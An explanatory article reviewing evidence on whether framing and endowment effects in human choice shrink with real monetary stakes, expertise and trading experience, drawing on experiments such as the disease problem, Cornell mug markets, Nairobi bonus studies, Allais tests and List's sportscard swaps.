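# Do decision biases shrink under real stakes, expertise and repeated experience? Evidence from people and language models

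## What are framing and endowment effects, and why might stakes or experience change them?

Framing and endowment effects are patterns in human choice that standard economic theory does not predict. A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same outcomes differently, for example as lives saved or as deaths. An endowment effect is valuing a thing more because one owns it. People show it when they ask more to sell an item than they would pay to buy it, or when they are reluctant to swap it for another. Much of the classic evidence comes from students who answered questionnaires or traded small objects in a classroom. Some economists therefore suspect that both effects fade when people risk real money, have expertise, or make the same decision repeatedly. There is a similar doubt about language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Researchers infer a model's values or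 goals from its answers to survey questions, but the model may choose differently when it acts and its choice has consequences.

### The disease problem

The standard example of framing comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia chose between two programmes to combat a disease expected to kill 600 people in the United States. One group of 152 students read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A. Another 155 students read about the same two programmes described by deaths. Under C, 400 people would die, while under D there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose C.

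But C is just A reworded, and D is B reworded. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently if they had received the other sheet. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

The framing effect replicates well, though usually at a smaller size. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports that across more than 40 studies built on the disease problem, people took the sure option 63% of the time in the "saved" wording and 41% of the time in the "die" wording. That gap is 22 points, compared with 50 in the original study. The review puts the effect at about 0.6 standard deviations, an estimate that also fits a survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries. It also describes one version in which the effect disappeared, where the sure option read "200 people will be saved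 and 400 people will die". It is unclear whether the effect disappeared because the option combined both frames or because it included the number that the usual wording leaves out.

### The mugs

*Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990) reports the classic experiments on ownership. The experimenters gave a coffee mug, worth $6 at the campus bookstore, to every other student in a Cornell class of 44. Owners marked whether they would sell at each price on a list, and the other students marked whether they would buy. Willingness to accept is the lowest price at which an owner would sell, and willingness to pay is the highest price at which a non-owner would buy. Because only seating decided who got a mug, the two medians should have been about equal and about 11 mugs should have changed hands. The median owner wanted $5.25. The median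 non-owner offered between $2.25 and $2.75 over four rounds, and no round produced more than four trades. The trades were real because the experimenters chose one round at random and carried it out.

To check whether the students were haggling out of habit or had misunderstood the forms, the experimenters had first run the same market with tokens redeemable for a stated sum of cash. Buying and selling prices for the tokens matched, and there was as much trade as theory predicts. In a later version with 59 students, a random draw set the price so that nobody could gain by misstating a value, and the median values were still $5.75 for sellers and $2.25 for buyers.

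To test whether sellers ask for more because they start out one mug richer, the experimenters added a group of "choosers", who had no mug and picked, at each price, between a mug and the money. Choosers had the same options as sellers, yet the median chooser valued the mug at $3.12, close to the buyers' $2.87, while sellers asked $7.12. Most of the gap therefore comes from reluctance to part with the mug rather than reluctance to spend.

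### Loss aversion, and what standard theory rules out

In standard choice theory, people rank final outcomes. Someone who maximises expected utility (the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed) may prefer A to B or B to A, depending on how she values lives. But she cannot consistently prefer both A to B and D to C, because the survivors are the same in both pairs. Similarly, owning a mug should not change its value to her, apart from the trivial effect of being a few dollars richer. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, calls the general requirement invariance: preferences should not depend on how the options are described or the method used to elicit them.

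The usual explanation of both failures is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Loss aversion is part of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually choose, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The mug's owner sees a sale as losing a mug, while the buyer sees a purchase as gaining one, so the owner values the mug more highly.

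The reversal in the disease problem comes mainly from diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each further life saved or lost adds less than the one before. Suppose that value goes with the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so the sure option is better. When the same outcomes are described as deaths, 400 certain deaths have a value of −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths has a value of −16.3, so the gamble is better. Doubling the weight of losses changes these values to −40 and −32.7, and the gamble is still better. Both the framing effect and the endowment effect depend on a reference point, but only the endowment effect requires losses to weigh more than gains. It would therefore not be surprising if experience weakened one effect but not the other.

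### Answers and choices

Answers to the disease problem are stated preferences, which people report without facing any consequences. The mug prices are closer to revealed preferences, which an observer infers from choices that have consequences for the chooser. Many economists trust only revealed preferences. *Choice and Process* (2020) describes a strict version of this method, in which an agent's real choices are the only admissible evidence for testing a theory of decision. The disease problem can never meet that standard because researchers can't let students decide who dies, so experiments on framing under real stakes have to use money or some other harmless substitute.

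### What money, skill and practice could each repair

People who expect biases to fade tend to mention incentives, expertise and repetition in one breath. They would mend different faults.

Incentives increase effort, so they should help where people answer carelessly or bluff because nothing is at stake. They should help little where people can't see that anything is wrong with their choice. Tversky and Kahneman argue that this is the normal case, because people seldom think of the other way to describe a problem. In one of their experiments, people made two choices side by side, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The most popular combination, chosen by 73%, was the sure gain with the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The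 two rejected options together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. With real payoffs, at a fiftieth of the size, 60% still chose the inferior combination. When a different group saw the sums already added up, all 86 people chose the better one. However, the largest real prize was $20 and only one participant in ten played for it, so the experiment is weak evidence about high stakes. Tests with very high payments came later.

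Expertise can supply methods like the one that corrected this error. A professional may know to add up linked decisions, to restate a percentage both ways, or what a mug sells for. This knowledge does not settle the disease problem, because arithmetic can show that programmes A and C are the same but not whether to play safe or gamble. *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) prints a 2015 email in which Kahneman recalled, from informal observation, that people who confront their own conflicting answers to this problem are "dumbfounded" and do not feel drawn to one wording as the truer one.

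Kahneman and colleagues expected no endowment effect for goods that people hold only to resell, because a dealer who sells stock has not lost anything she meant to keep. A dealer who shows no endowment effect for her stock may therefore never have had one, so her case would not show that practice removes the bias.

Repetition corrects a mistake only if the feedback exposes it. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2017), in *Preference Discovery*, separate learning the rules of an institution from learning one's own tastes. A few rounds may teach someone how an auction works. Tastes are harder to learn because a person who wrongly believes that she dislikes something will not try it, so nothing corrects her. Similarly, a student who keeps her mug rather than sell it for $5 sees no sign that she made a mistake. In the Cornell class, the selling price did not change over four rounds. Kahneman and colleagues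 concluded that the gap between selling and buying prices was stable across their experiments, but in one of them, with a class of 74 students, the ratio of the median selling price to the median buying price fell from 3.8 to 1.8 over five rounds. List (2003), in *Does market experience eliminate market anomalies?*, later studied the question with real traders.

Real money can narrow the gap between selling and buying prices before people have had any practice. Kahneman and colleagues cite an earlier study of a public good in which mean selling prices were 77 times mean buying prices in a hypothetical survey. The ratio was 6.1 in the first auction that could be binding and 5.6 in the last of the series. Nearly all of the fall therefore came with the move from survey to auction, though comparing only the survey with the last auction could make it look like learning.

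### Does experience find preferences or make them?

Disagreements over particular biases reflect two views of what a preference is. One is the discovered preference hypothesis, which the economist Charles Plott set out in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). It holds that people have stable, coherent preferences but do not always act on them when a task is new. They find out what they want by "reflection and practice", a phrase of Plott's that Tufano quotes in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?* (2008). In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott had granted that direct tests can reject rational choice theory, but he defended keeping it because no rival accomplishes as much. Kahneman and Tversky made a claim similar to Plott's hypothesis in a passage of their 1979 paper on prospect theory that Sugden singles out. They wrote,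 without offering evidence, that people normally correct inconsistent preferences once they notice them.

The constructed preference view grew out of work by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. It holds that people often have no ready-made ranking of their options, so they form one when asked, and the way they are asked affects the result. The main evidence is the preference reversal, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic offered pairs of bets on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance to win 12 chips (otherwise lose 24), and the riskier bet gave a 2 in 12 chance to win 79 chips (otherwise lose 5). Both are worth 9 chips on average. People chose the two about equally often, yet 87% of those who chose the safer bet then set a higher selling price on the riskier one. People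 focus more on the size of the prize when setting a price and more on the odds when choosing. Slovic limits the claim to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, so it doesn't extend to familiar preferences such as a taste in coffee.

In 1979, Plott and David Grether set out to discredit preference reversals. They listed thirteen ways the result might be an artefact and paid their participants, but the reversals persisted much as before. Other economists eventually eliminated them in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. One camp will say that these markets revealed people's true preferences, while the other will say that the penalties trained people to be consistent.

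If people have underlying preferences that they can discover, biases should shrink as stakes and experience grow, and differently worded questions should come to get the same answer, regardless of how people gained their experience. A novice's survey answer would then be an inaccurate measure of a real preference. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, describe the anomalies as errors in stated preference that should disappear as people gain experience of the relevant kind of decision. The hypothesis is hard to refute because any bias that remains can be blamed on too little money or too little practice. Kahneman complained in 1996 that Plott simply assumes rationality is latent whenever people don't display it.

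If people construct their preferences, higher stakes should make them do so more carefully but from much the same materials, so a bias may persist or shrink. Experience may well make their choices more consistent, but which choices they settle on should depend on what they have experienced. A bias that fades with practice therefore does not by itself show whether preferences are constructed. The better test is whether people with different histories come to make the same choices.

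Tufano ran such a test on 200 students, whom he divided at random into 32 small markets. They stated, over six rounds, how much money they would need to drink 60 ml of vinegar mixed with a soft drink. The median bid set the price, and those who had bid less drank the mixture and took the money. In the simplest version of the constructed view that he considers, each bid $b$ moves part of the way towards the last price $p$:

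$$b_t = b_{t-1} + \theta\,(p_{t-1} - b_{t-1}), \qquad 0 \le \theta \le 1$$

The price carries no information about how vinegar tastes to a particular student, so on the discovered view the average bid should stay the same across markets. Instead, bids converged within each market while the averages of different markets diverged. Differences between markets accounted for 17% of the variation in bids in the first round and 57% in the last. Someone observing a single market would have seen disagreement shrink with practice, as the discovered view allows, without knowing that other markets were settling on different prices. Vinegar does strongly favor the constructed view, though, because nobody arrives with a price in mind for drinking it. Plott's hypothesis has a better chance of holding among people who trade familiar goods for a living.

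## Do people become less biased when real money is at stake?

The simplest way to test whether money reduces a bias is to offer some people a small reward for a right answer and others a very large one. Few researchers have done this, because paying students in rich countries enough to matter to them quickly uses up a research budget. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, avoided this problem by testing 1,236 university students in Nairobi. The smaller bonus was 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30), which is normal laboratory pay after adjusting for local prices. The larger was 13,000 shillings, more than the median participant's monthly earnings of 12,000.

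### Questions with a right answer

The students answered questions that usually provoke one of four errors. One question concerned a 40-year-old woman with a positive mammogram. About 1% of women screened at that age have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of those who have it and for 9.6% of those who don't. Her chance of having cancer is therefore

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.80}{0.01 \times 0.80 + 0.99 \times 0.096} \approx 7.8\%$$

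Most people give a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is, an error that psychologists call base-rate neglect.

The Wason selection task tests whether people look for evidence that could refute a rule. Four cards show 3, 8, green and brown, and people choose which to turn over to check the rule that every card with an even number is green on the other side. Only the 8 and the brown card can break the rule, yet many people turn over the green one. The Cognitive Reflection Test contains puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. If a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 shillings, though 10 comes to mind first.

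The remaining task measured anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Students first said whether light takes more or less than a given time to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, then made their own estimate. The given time was either about 20 minutes or about 80, depending on the last digit of the student's phone number.

Participants first answered two unpaid questions, before being told about any bonus. They then answered two questions on a different bias for either a small or a large bonus, assigned at random by session. The comparison between the two bonuses is therefore sound, but differences between paid and unpaid answers could also reflect practice or fatigue.

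In the study by Enke and colleagues, the large bonus made students try harder but hardly changed the share of correct answers. Students who could win it spent about 40% longer on each question than those who could win the small one, an extra 72 seconds on average. Students offered the small bonus spent no more time than those offered no bonus. Two of the tasks also had easier versions. One gave the base rates as numbers of people, and the other used Wason cards describing drinkers in a bar whose ages the student had to check.

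| Task | No bonus | $1.30 bonus | $130 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 34% | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates as percentages | 11% | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates as numbers of people | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Wason task, abstract | 12% | 19% | 14% |
| Wason task, set in a bar | 53% | 59% | 62% |

Raising the bonus from small to large produced a statistically significant gain only on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Anchoring did not weaken, as each extra point in the anchor raised the estimate by 0.49 points with the small bonus and 0.51 with the large one. With the small bonus, a student with an anchor of 80 guessed about 29 points higher than one with an anchor of 20. Even with a month's income at stake, error rates ran from about 40% to 90%.

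The sample was large enough for some of these null results to rule out an improvement of more than 4 points on the abstract base-rate question and more than 3 on the abstract Wason task. The results are less conclusive for the easier versions, where a gain of 14 to 18 points remains possible.

Enke and colleagues suggest that effort helps people check a first impulse but does not give them a method they lack. The intuitive answer to the bat-and-ball problem is easy to check, because if the ball cost 10 shillings, the bat would cost 110 and the total would be 120 instead of 110. People who leave out the base rate have no similar check to warn them. Among students offered the same bonus, those who spent an extra minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to answer it correctly. This is only a correlation, and the slower students may have been those who found the question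 hard. The students were also fairly confident in their mostly wrong answers at every bonus level, so some may have seen no reason to keep working.

Experts expected the bonuses to help more than they did. Enke and colleagues told 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students with some training in experimental economics how the unpaid group had performed, and asked them to forecast how the paid groups would do. On average, they predicted that the small bonus would improve performance by 25% and that the large one would add another 25%. They correctly predicted that the biases would persist, but when a forecast fell outside the margin of error around the true result, it was too high nine times out of ten.

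Older experiments with smaller payments point the same way. Preference reversals persisted when Grether and Plott paid their participants in 1979, and Camerer and Hogarth (1999) reviewed 74 experiments on pay and concluded that "no replicated study has made rationality violations disappear purely by raising incentives". Gneezy (2026), in *Experimental methods*, cites a partial exception, the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Far fewer people committed it with modest pay than in Tversky and Kahneman's original unpaid experiments, though comparing participants across separate experiments gives weaker evidence than comparing them within one.

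Real money often changes how people behave without making them more rational. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, counts 36 studies in Camerer and Hogarth's review that compared hypothetical with real stakes. In 26 of them, the stakes shifted the typical answer on at least one measure. Real stakes also tend to reduce the scatter of answers around what theory predicts.

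### Choices without a right answer

Enke and colleagues deliberately picked tasks that have a correct answer. Framing and endowment effects concern preferences, where no single choice is wrong. Nobody can mark a student down for saving 200 people for certain or for asking $7 for a mug, and the fault, if there is one, lies in how two choices fit together. The Allais paradox is closer to this kind of case. The French economist Maurice Allais devised it in 1953 as a challenge to expected utility theory. It has two pairs of options, in which X stands for some sum of money:

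- **Pair 1.** A pays X for certain. B pays 5X with a probability of 10%, X with a probability of 89%, and nothing with a probability of 1%.
- **Pair 2.** A pays X with a probability of 11% and otherwise nothing. B pays 5X with a probability of 10% and otherwise nothing.

Many people take A in the first pair and B in the second. Someone who maximises expected utility can't do this. If $u$ is the utility of a sum and $u(0) = 0$, she takes A in the first pair when

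$$u(X) > 0.10\,u(5X) + 0.89\,u(X), \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad 0.11\,u(X) > 0.10\,u(5X)$$

The second inequality is also the condition for choosing A in the second pair. Both options in the first pair include an 89% chance of X, so under the independence axiom that chance should cancel out. Many people still give it weight because it makes option A certain.

Allais thought the sums had to be large for this to happen. His own X was 100 million old francs, or about $3.25 million today. *How Real is Hypothetical?* (Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on 955 students, again in Nairobi. X was 100 shillings (about 80 cents) for some students and 10,000 shillings for others. At the higher level, the top prize was 50,000 shillings, or four to five months' income. At each level, some students played for real money and others answered hypothetically.

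The students who played for money each made only one choice, from one of the two pairs. If they had made both choices, with one drawn at random for payment, the "certain" option would have paid out only if that choice was drawn, and the experiment would have lost the certainty it was meant to test. Because each student chose only once, the results can't show which individuals were inconsistent, so Gneezy and colleagues compared groups. If people follow expected utility, the same share should choose A in both pairs. The gap between the two shares measures the departure from the theory.

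| Stakes | Chose A in pair 1 | Chose A in pair 2 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, low | 15% | 5% | 10 |
| Real, high | 56% | 32% | 24 |
| Hypothetical, low | 28% | 11% | 17 |
| Hypothetical, high | 48% | 17% | 31 |

When the real stakes rose a hundredfold, the gap between the two shares more than doubled, so people moved further from expected utility. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because random mistakes push both shares towards 50%, which tends to narrow the gap, and people presumably make fewer mistakes when a month's income is at stake.

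Part of the explanation may be that low stakes hide the inconsistency. When X was 80 cents, nearly everyone took the gamble in both pairs, which left little room for a gap. Gneezy and colleagues show how this can happen in rank-dependent utility, a common generalisation of expected utility in which people replace each probability $p$ with a distorted weight $\pi(p)$. If $v$ is the value of a sum, a person shows the paradox when

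$$1 + \frac{1 - \pi(0.99)}{\pi(0.10)} \;>\; \frac{v(5X)}{v(X)} \;>\; \frac{\pi(0.11)}{\pi(0.10)}$$

Without distortion, both ends equal 1.1 and nothing can lie between them. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.15, an 11% chance 0.16 and a 99% chance 0.94. The range then runs from about 1.07 to 1.4. If $4 is worth nearly five times as much to her as 80 cents, that ratio is far above the range and she gambles in both pairs. With the same weights but larger sums, five months' income might be worth only 1.3 times as much to her as one month's. That ratio is inside the range, so she contradicts herself.

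The disease problem also asks people to choose between a sure outcome and a gamble, so high stakes could conceivably strengthen a framing effect too. Gneezy and colleagues did not vary the wording, so we can't tell from their result whether this happens.

### Is it better to imagine a large sum or to play for a small one?

In the Allais experiment, choices over large hypothetical sums were a better guide to choices over large real sums than choices over small real sums were, contrary to what experimental economists generally expect. In the first pair, 56% of students took the sure option when the stakes were real and high, compared with 48% when they were high but hypothetical and 15% when they were real but small. In the second pair, the three figures were 32%, 17% and 5%. Students also took about as long over a large hypothetical choice as over a large real one, with medians of 136 and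 137 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for a small real choice.

A plausible reason is that certainty appeals to people only when they have something substantial to lose. Anyone can imagine regretting the loss of a month's income, but few people will give up a good gamble to protect 80 cents. The hypothetical question's advantage over small real sums is clearer for the individual choices than for the paradox itself. The hypothetical question produced a gap of 31 points, which was 7 points away from the real high-stakes gap, compared with 14 points for small real sums, but the difference between those distances is not statistically significant. Students who only imagined the large sums also underestimated how cautious real money would make them, especially in the second pair.

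Kühberger and colleagues (2002) had reached a similar conclusion after multiplying the stakes in their experiment by 25. People became more cautious at the higher stakes, and hypothetical choices with the full amounts predicted the size of that change far better than real choices with scaled-down amounts did.

Holt and Laury (2002) had participants make ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, with the odds of the higher prize improving from one choice to the next. With prizes below $4, about two-thirds of people were averse to risk. When they multiplied the real prizes by 20, 50 and 90, people became much more cautious, but multiplying hypothetical prizes changed little. *High Stakes Behavior with Low Payoffs* concludes that neither hypothetical nor low-paid choices are a good guide to high-paid ones. The ten-choice list is a noisy measure of risk aversion, however. Gneezy points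 out that some people, and often many, switch back and forth between the two lotteries as the odds improve, which suggests that they have not understood the task.

In both experiments, large real sums made people more cautious than large imaginary ones, so imagining high stakes doesn't reproduce their full effect. The two sets of results conflict on how much of the effect it does reproduce. Caution is different from bias, though, and a test for one can miss a change in the other.

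### Equal averages can hide a changed bias

Researchers who want to avoid paying participants often cite studies in which paid and unpaid people gave the same answers on average. Hackethal and colleagues (2023), for example, found no significant difference in risk-taking on three of four standard tasks. On the fourth, students and professional investors took slightly less risk when they were paid. Fitzgerald objects that such results cannot show whether a framing effect depends on the stakes, because the gap between answers to two wordings can change while the overall average stays the same.

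Suppose 70% of people choose the safe option when the outcomes are described as gains and 40% when they are described as losses, under hypothetical stakes. Suppose the figures under real stakes are 60% and 50%. If equal numbers of people read each description, the average is 55% in both cases. A researcher who compared only the averages would report that stakes make no difference, although the framing effect has fallen from 30 percentage points to 10.

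Fitzgerald puts the argument in a simple model. Let $D$ be 1 for the gain wording and 0 for the loss wording, and let $S$ be 1 for hypothetical stakes and 0 for real ones. The average share $Y$ who choose the safe option in each group is then

$$Y = \alpha + \beta_1 D + \beta_2 S + \beta_3 (D \times S)$$

In the example, $\alpha$ is 50, $\beta_1$ is 10, $\beta_2$ is −10 and $\beta_3$ is 20. The hypothetical bias in the framing effect is $\beta_3$, or 20 points. The usual comparison of averages measures the hypothetical bias in the level. When half the people see each wording, that bias is $\beta_2$ plus half of $\beta_3$, which is zero here. An experiment that changes only the stakes can't separate the two biases. To estimate $\beta_3$, a researcher has to assign both the wording and the stakes at random.

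Such experiments are rare, but Fitzgerald found three with public data. One tests framing directly in a dictator game, where one person divides money between herself and an anonymous stranger. Some participants found €5 in their own envelope and decided how much to give, while others found it in the stranger's envelope and decided how much to take. On average, people left the stranger about 9 percentage points more of the money when it was hypothetical than when it was real.

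In a 2024 working paper, Fitzgerald estimates that the effect of the "give" wording, compared with the "take" wording, was 9.5 points lower under hypothetical stakes than under real ones. The standard error is 5.2 points, so the true difference could be close to zero or close to 20 points. The experiment had 348 observations, which is a small sample for detecting a change in a framing effect, though a reasonable one for detecting the effect itself.

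In the Nairobi data, people gave lower estimates when offered a small bonus, but they were about as biased by the anchor. Fitzgerald found that unpaid estimates were about 6 points higher on average than those given for the bonus. The effect of a one-point increase in the anchor differed by only 0.02 points between paid and unpaid estimates.

Buyers' answers alone can't predict how hypothetical stakes change the endowment effect, the gap between selling and buying prices, because sellers' answers can shift too. People usually overstate what they would pay when they don't have to pay it, and estimates of the excess range from 35% to 200% in the meta-analyses that Fitzgerald cites. That alone would make the gap smaller in surveys. But in the public-good study that Kahneman and colleagues cited, the gap was far larger in the survey than in the auction.

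People in these studies may also think that hypothetical money is real. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026) found no significant difference in generosity between real and hypothetical money at £1, but people were more selfish with real money at £5. In a separate test with 299 people, many who had read standard hypothetical instructions still expected to be paid. Only an explicit statement that "unfortunately, the money is not real" cleared up the confusion. Some studies may therefore have found no difference between real and hypothetical stakes because people in the hypothetical group thought they were playing for real money.

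### Framing effects with real payoffs

There is little direct evidence on framing under real stakes. Kühberger notes that most research on risky-choice framing asks people to imagine a situation and make a choice that has no real consequences. Real losses are hard to study because few people will volunteer to risk their own money, so researchers give participants money first and let them lose some of it.

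In Kühberger's illustration, one group chooses between winning $2 for certain and a one-third chance of winning $6. The other group receives $6 and chooses between losing $4 for certain and a two-thirds chance of losing it all. The final sums are the same, so standard theory predicts the same choices. But the second group holds money that it can lose, whereas in a pure framing experiment only the description differs. Kühberger calls a difference between the two groups' choices a reflection effect and says that researchers report it frequently. People therefore tend to play safe with gains and gamble with losses when payoffs are real too, but this doesn't show that a change of wording alone would affect their choices as much.

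A systematic review, *When piloting health services interventions, what predicts real world behaviours?*, lists framing effects among those that may be larger in hypothetical decisions than in real ones, but it cites only one empirical study for this.

In *Why use real and hypothetical payoffs?*, Kühberger (2001) argues that the worry about payment is largely misplaced. He thinks decision making is hypothetical at its core, which makes hypothetical payoffs a legitimate way to study it. He accepts that features of the context can influence the process, but argues that without a theory of those features, running every experiment with both real and hypothetical payoffs wastes money. Fitzgerald disagrees and wants economists to keep real stakes as the norm, if necessary by paying out only some choices or some participants at random. The Allais results partly support both views. Students could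 imagine a large sum well enough to show the paradox, but in the second pair the safer option was nearly twice as popular when the money was real.

### How publication bias can imitate a fading effect

Few experiments vary both wording and stakes, and comparing separate studies from the laboratory and ordinary life can mislead, as research on loss-framed pay shows. An employer can pay a worker $1 for each unit she produces, or promise her $100 and deduct $1 for each unit she falls short of 100. Up to 100 units, she earns the same for the same output under either contract, but under the second a poor performance feels like a loss, so a loss-averse worker should try harder.

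*A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity* (Ferraro and Tracy, 2022) combined 26 experiments on such contracts. Loss framing raised productivity by 0.33 standard deviations in laboratory experiments, but by only 0.02 in field experiments with workers in factories, schools and car dealerships. The framing effect therefore appears to be strong among students but almost absent in real jobs.

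Ferraro and Tracy offer publication bias as another explanation. The median laboratory experiment had 114 participants, and the median field experiment had 236. Estimates from small experiments vary widely, and if researchers and journals favour the striking ones, the published average will be too high. Field experiments are expensive and unusual, so they are more likely to be published whatever their results. When Ferraro and Tracy applied a standard correction, which adds hypothetical studies to make the spread of estimates symmetrical, the laboratory estimate fell to 0.02 as well.

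The laboratory average also depended heavily on two studies that were easy to overlook. One was in a government report, and the other was in an article about cheating whose title and abstract did not mention the result. Without those two studies, the laboratory average would have been 0.52.

The correction is crude, with a margin of error from −0.19 to 0.23, so Ferraro and Tracy ran a larger laboratory experiment in which 268 students counted the ones in grids of zeros and ones. In one round, each student earned 25 cents a grid (the gain contract). In another, each received $25 in cash at the start and gave back 25 cents for every grid short of 100 (the loss contract). Students completed an average of 30.2 grids under the loss contract and 29.3 under the gain contract, a difference of 0.12 standard deviations. The improvement was detectable only among the 22% who said they preferred the loss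 contract. These results suggest that the effect is real but small, and that much of the apparent drop between laboratory and field came from inflated laboratory figures.

Psychologists more often ask hypothetical questions and economists more often pay participants, so hypothetical and paid studies may also differ in their participants and procedures. Fitzgerald raises this objection to a meta-analysis that found anchoring effects of similar size with and without real stakes. Differences between the disciplines could have hidden a true effect of money in that meta-analysis. Publication bias is also a risk when comparing hypothetical and paid studies, because it could make money appear to have an effect when it has none.

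## Does trading experience remove the endowment effect?

Trading experience takes months or years to build, so List ran his 2003 study at markets where people already had it. One was a sportscard show, where dealers and collectors trade cards and other sports memorabilia, and the other was a market for collectors' pins set up by Walt Disney World in Florida. Some people at these markets trade constantly and others hardly ever, so he could give them all the same test and compare experienced and inexperienced traders.

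### The swap test

List borrowed the test from a 1989 experiment by the economist Jack Knetsch, who gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered them a swap. 89% of those given the mug kept it, as did 90% of those given the chocolate. Nobody in a swap test has to name a price, so a habit of haggling can't produce the result.

Standard theory predicts that half the people will swap, even if one item is more popular. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer the mug. If the experimenter hands out the items at random, a share $1-p$ of the mug owners will want to swap, and so will a share $p$ of the chocolate owners. The average of the two rates is

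$$\frac{(1-p)+p}{2} = 50\%$$

At the sportscard show, 148 people filled in a survey and received one of two souvenirs in return, either a ticket stub from the game in which Cal Ripken Jr. broke the world record for consecutive baseball games played or a certificate marking the pitcher Nolan Ryan's 300th win. Of the 74 dealers, 45% swapped their souvenir for the other one. Among visitors who were not dealers, 47% of those who made at least six trades a month swapped (14 of 30), compared with 7% of those who traded less often (3 of 44). Experienced collectors at the pin market also behaved much as theory predicts.

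The difference between 47% and 7% is far too large to be chance. It is less certain that the experienced visitors had no bias at all, because 14 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 64%.

Swap rates are also a poor measure of how large people's reluctance to trade is in dollars. Experimenters pick items of similar value, so many people barely care which one they take home. Suppose the difference in value between the two items varies evenly across people, from $1 in favour of the one they hold to $1 in favour of the other. A reluctance to trade worth 50 cents would cut the swap rate from 50% to 25%. If the differences ran up to $10 either way, the same reluctance would cut it only to 47.5%. Experienced collectors might therefore swap more often than novices because they have stronger preferences about memorabilia, even if they are just as reluctant to trade.

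### Does the market teach people or select them?

List's comparison does not separate the effect of experience from selection. People who part with their belongings easily may trade more and become dealers, while people who hate doing so may stay away or lose money and leave. Most of the remaining traders would then be unbiased even if trading had not reduced anyone's bias.

In the 2003 study, List tried to separate learning from selection with statistical models, but he later acknowledged that the answer depended on his modelling assumptions. He also brought people back for four weekly trading sessions. The endowment effect shrank over the month but didn't disappear, which suggests that people do learn, though slowly.

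In an experiment published in 2011, List assigned trading experience at random. At a sportscard show near Chicago in September 2007, he recruited 60 people who made no trades in a typical month and agreed to come back. All of them took the swap test. Half then received a bundle of cards and memorabilia worth about $25, and a ticket in a $500 lottery for every trade they made with local dealers. List had asked the dealers beforehand what they wanted to buy, so that the bundles would be easy to trade. The other half received no bundle. He repeated the test with new items in December and February, and gave the first group another bundle in December.

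| Share who swapped | Without the bundle | With the bundle |
|---|---|---|
| September | 13% (4 of 30) | 10% (3 of 30) |
| December | 11% (3 of 28) | 34% (10 of 29) |
| February | 21% (6 of 29) | 55% (16 of 29) |

Only two people dropped out for good, partly because List had promised $500 each to 20 randomly drawn participants if they came to every session. The conclusion would have held even if all the missing people had behaved in the way least favourable to learning. Selection can't explain the difference in February, because who got a bundle was random.

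The size of the effect is much less certain. The February difference is 34 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 11 to 58. List also suspects that his rewards contributed to the difference. He had paid one group to trade for five months, and these people may have thought he wanted them to trade with him too. An experiment that gave people time in the market without rewarding every trade would avoid this problem, but many of them might then hardly trade.

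Selection may still play a role alongside learning. Fehr and Kübler (2022), in *The Endowment Effect in the General Population*, ran a swap test on about 2,800 members of a representative panel of German households. Interviewers gave each respondent either a towel or a notebook with a pen, both worth about €5, and offered a swap at the end of the interview. 32% swapped, and they were more likely to own shares and to move house within the following year. Owning shares could have taught people to trade, but the house moves came after the test, so they could not have taught people to swap. A general readiness to give things up could explain both associations, and people who have it may well be the ones who take up trading.

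### What could a trader be learning?

List's explanation is that experienced people are surer of their preferences, or of what goods are worth. This is close to Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, and it fits a test on unusual collectors' items well. It fits less well with the results of List (2004), *Neoclassical Theory Versus Prospect Theory*, which used mugs and chocolate bars at the sportscard market. Among more than 375 people, the inexperienced again tended to keep what they had received, while those with intense experience of trading cards largely did not. Trading cards seems unlikely to teach people whether they prefer a mug or a chocolate bar.

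The change also appears mainly when people sell. The working-paper version of List's study reports that traders with intense experience are more willing to part with what they own. In his separate experiments on prices, experienced people asked about $17 less for an item than inexperienced people, but offered only $2 to $4 more to buy it. List suggests that people overestimate how much giving something up will hurt, and learn otherwise after doing it a few times. Most adults buy things every day but almost never sell anything, so they have little chance to learn this.

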